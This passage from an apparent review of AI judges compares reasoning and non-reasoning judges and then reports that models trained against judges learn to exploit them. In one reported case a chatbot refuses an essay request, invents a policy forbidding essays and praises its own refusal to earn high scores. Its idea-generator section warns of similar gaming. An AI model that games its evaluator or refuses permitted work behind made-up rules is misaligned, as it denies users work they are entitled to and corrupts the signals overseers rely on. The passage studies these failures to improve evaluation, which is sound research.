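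Even untrained judges usually benefit from some reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that thinking models beat non-thinking ones even when the non-thinking models were given worked examples or rubrics. On a multilingual test, the thinking model scored 84.5 and the non-thinking one 75.6. But *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of agents that operate computers, found that more thinking raised the weakest judge's score by a few points and the best judge's by almost nothing. Combining the three best judges by majority vote added only about one point, because they tended to make the same mistakes. This fits the common-error argument and suggests that a better signal would help a strong judge more than extra time would.

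### Learning to please the judge

A judge that rates existing work accurately may still be unreliable for training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues used their judges to train chatbots. With quick judges, the chatbots' rewards kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. With high-effort reasoning judges, the chatbots' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. Low-effort judges gave less protection against the decline.

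But the improvement came from tricking the judge, gpt-oss-120b. When asked for an essay about the habits of successful people, one small chatbot refused, invented a policy that forbade essays and added a note praising its own refusal. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. In a public creative-writing test, the chatbot scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

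Longer reasoning made the judge harder to fool in simple ways, and training then produced a more elaborate deception. An idea generator could similarly learn to write abstracts that sound important. Tong and colleagues' generator is exposed to this risk because the AI panel that evaluated it was given the same question and prompt as the judge that trained it. They point out that the panel correctly picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. However, those papers didn't come from a model that had learned over thousands of training attempts what such a judge prefers.

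The human comparisons by Goel and colleagues and Xin and colleagues are a better safeguard, although experts can also fall for a persuasive plan. Carrying out a random sample of the generator's ideas would be a stronger check. The sample could be small, since it would only have to show whether the ideas the judge rates highly work better than the others.
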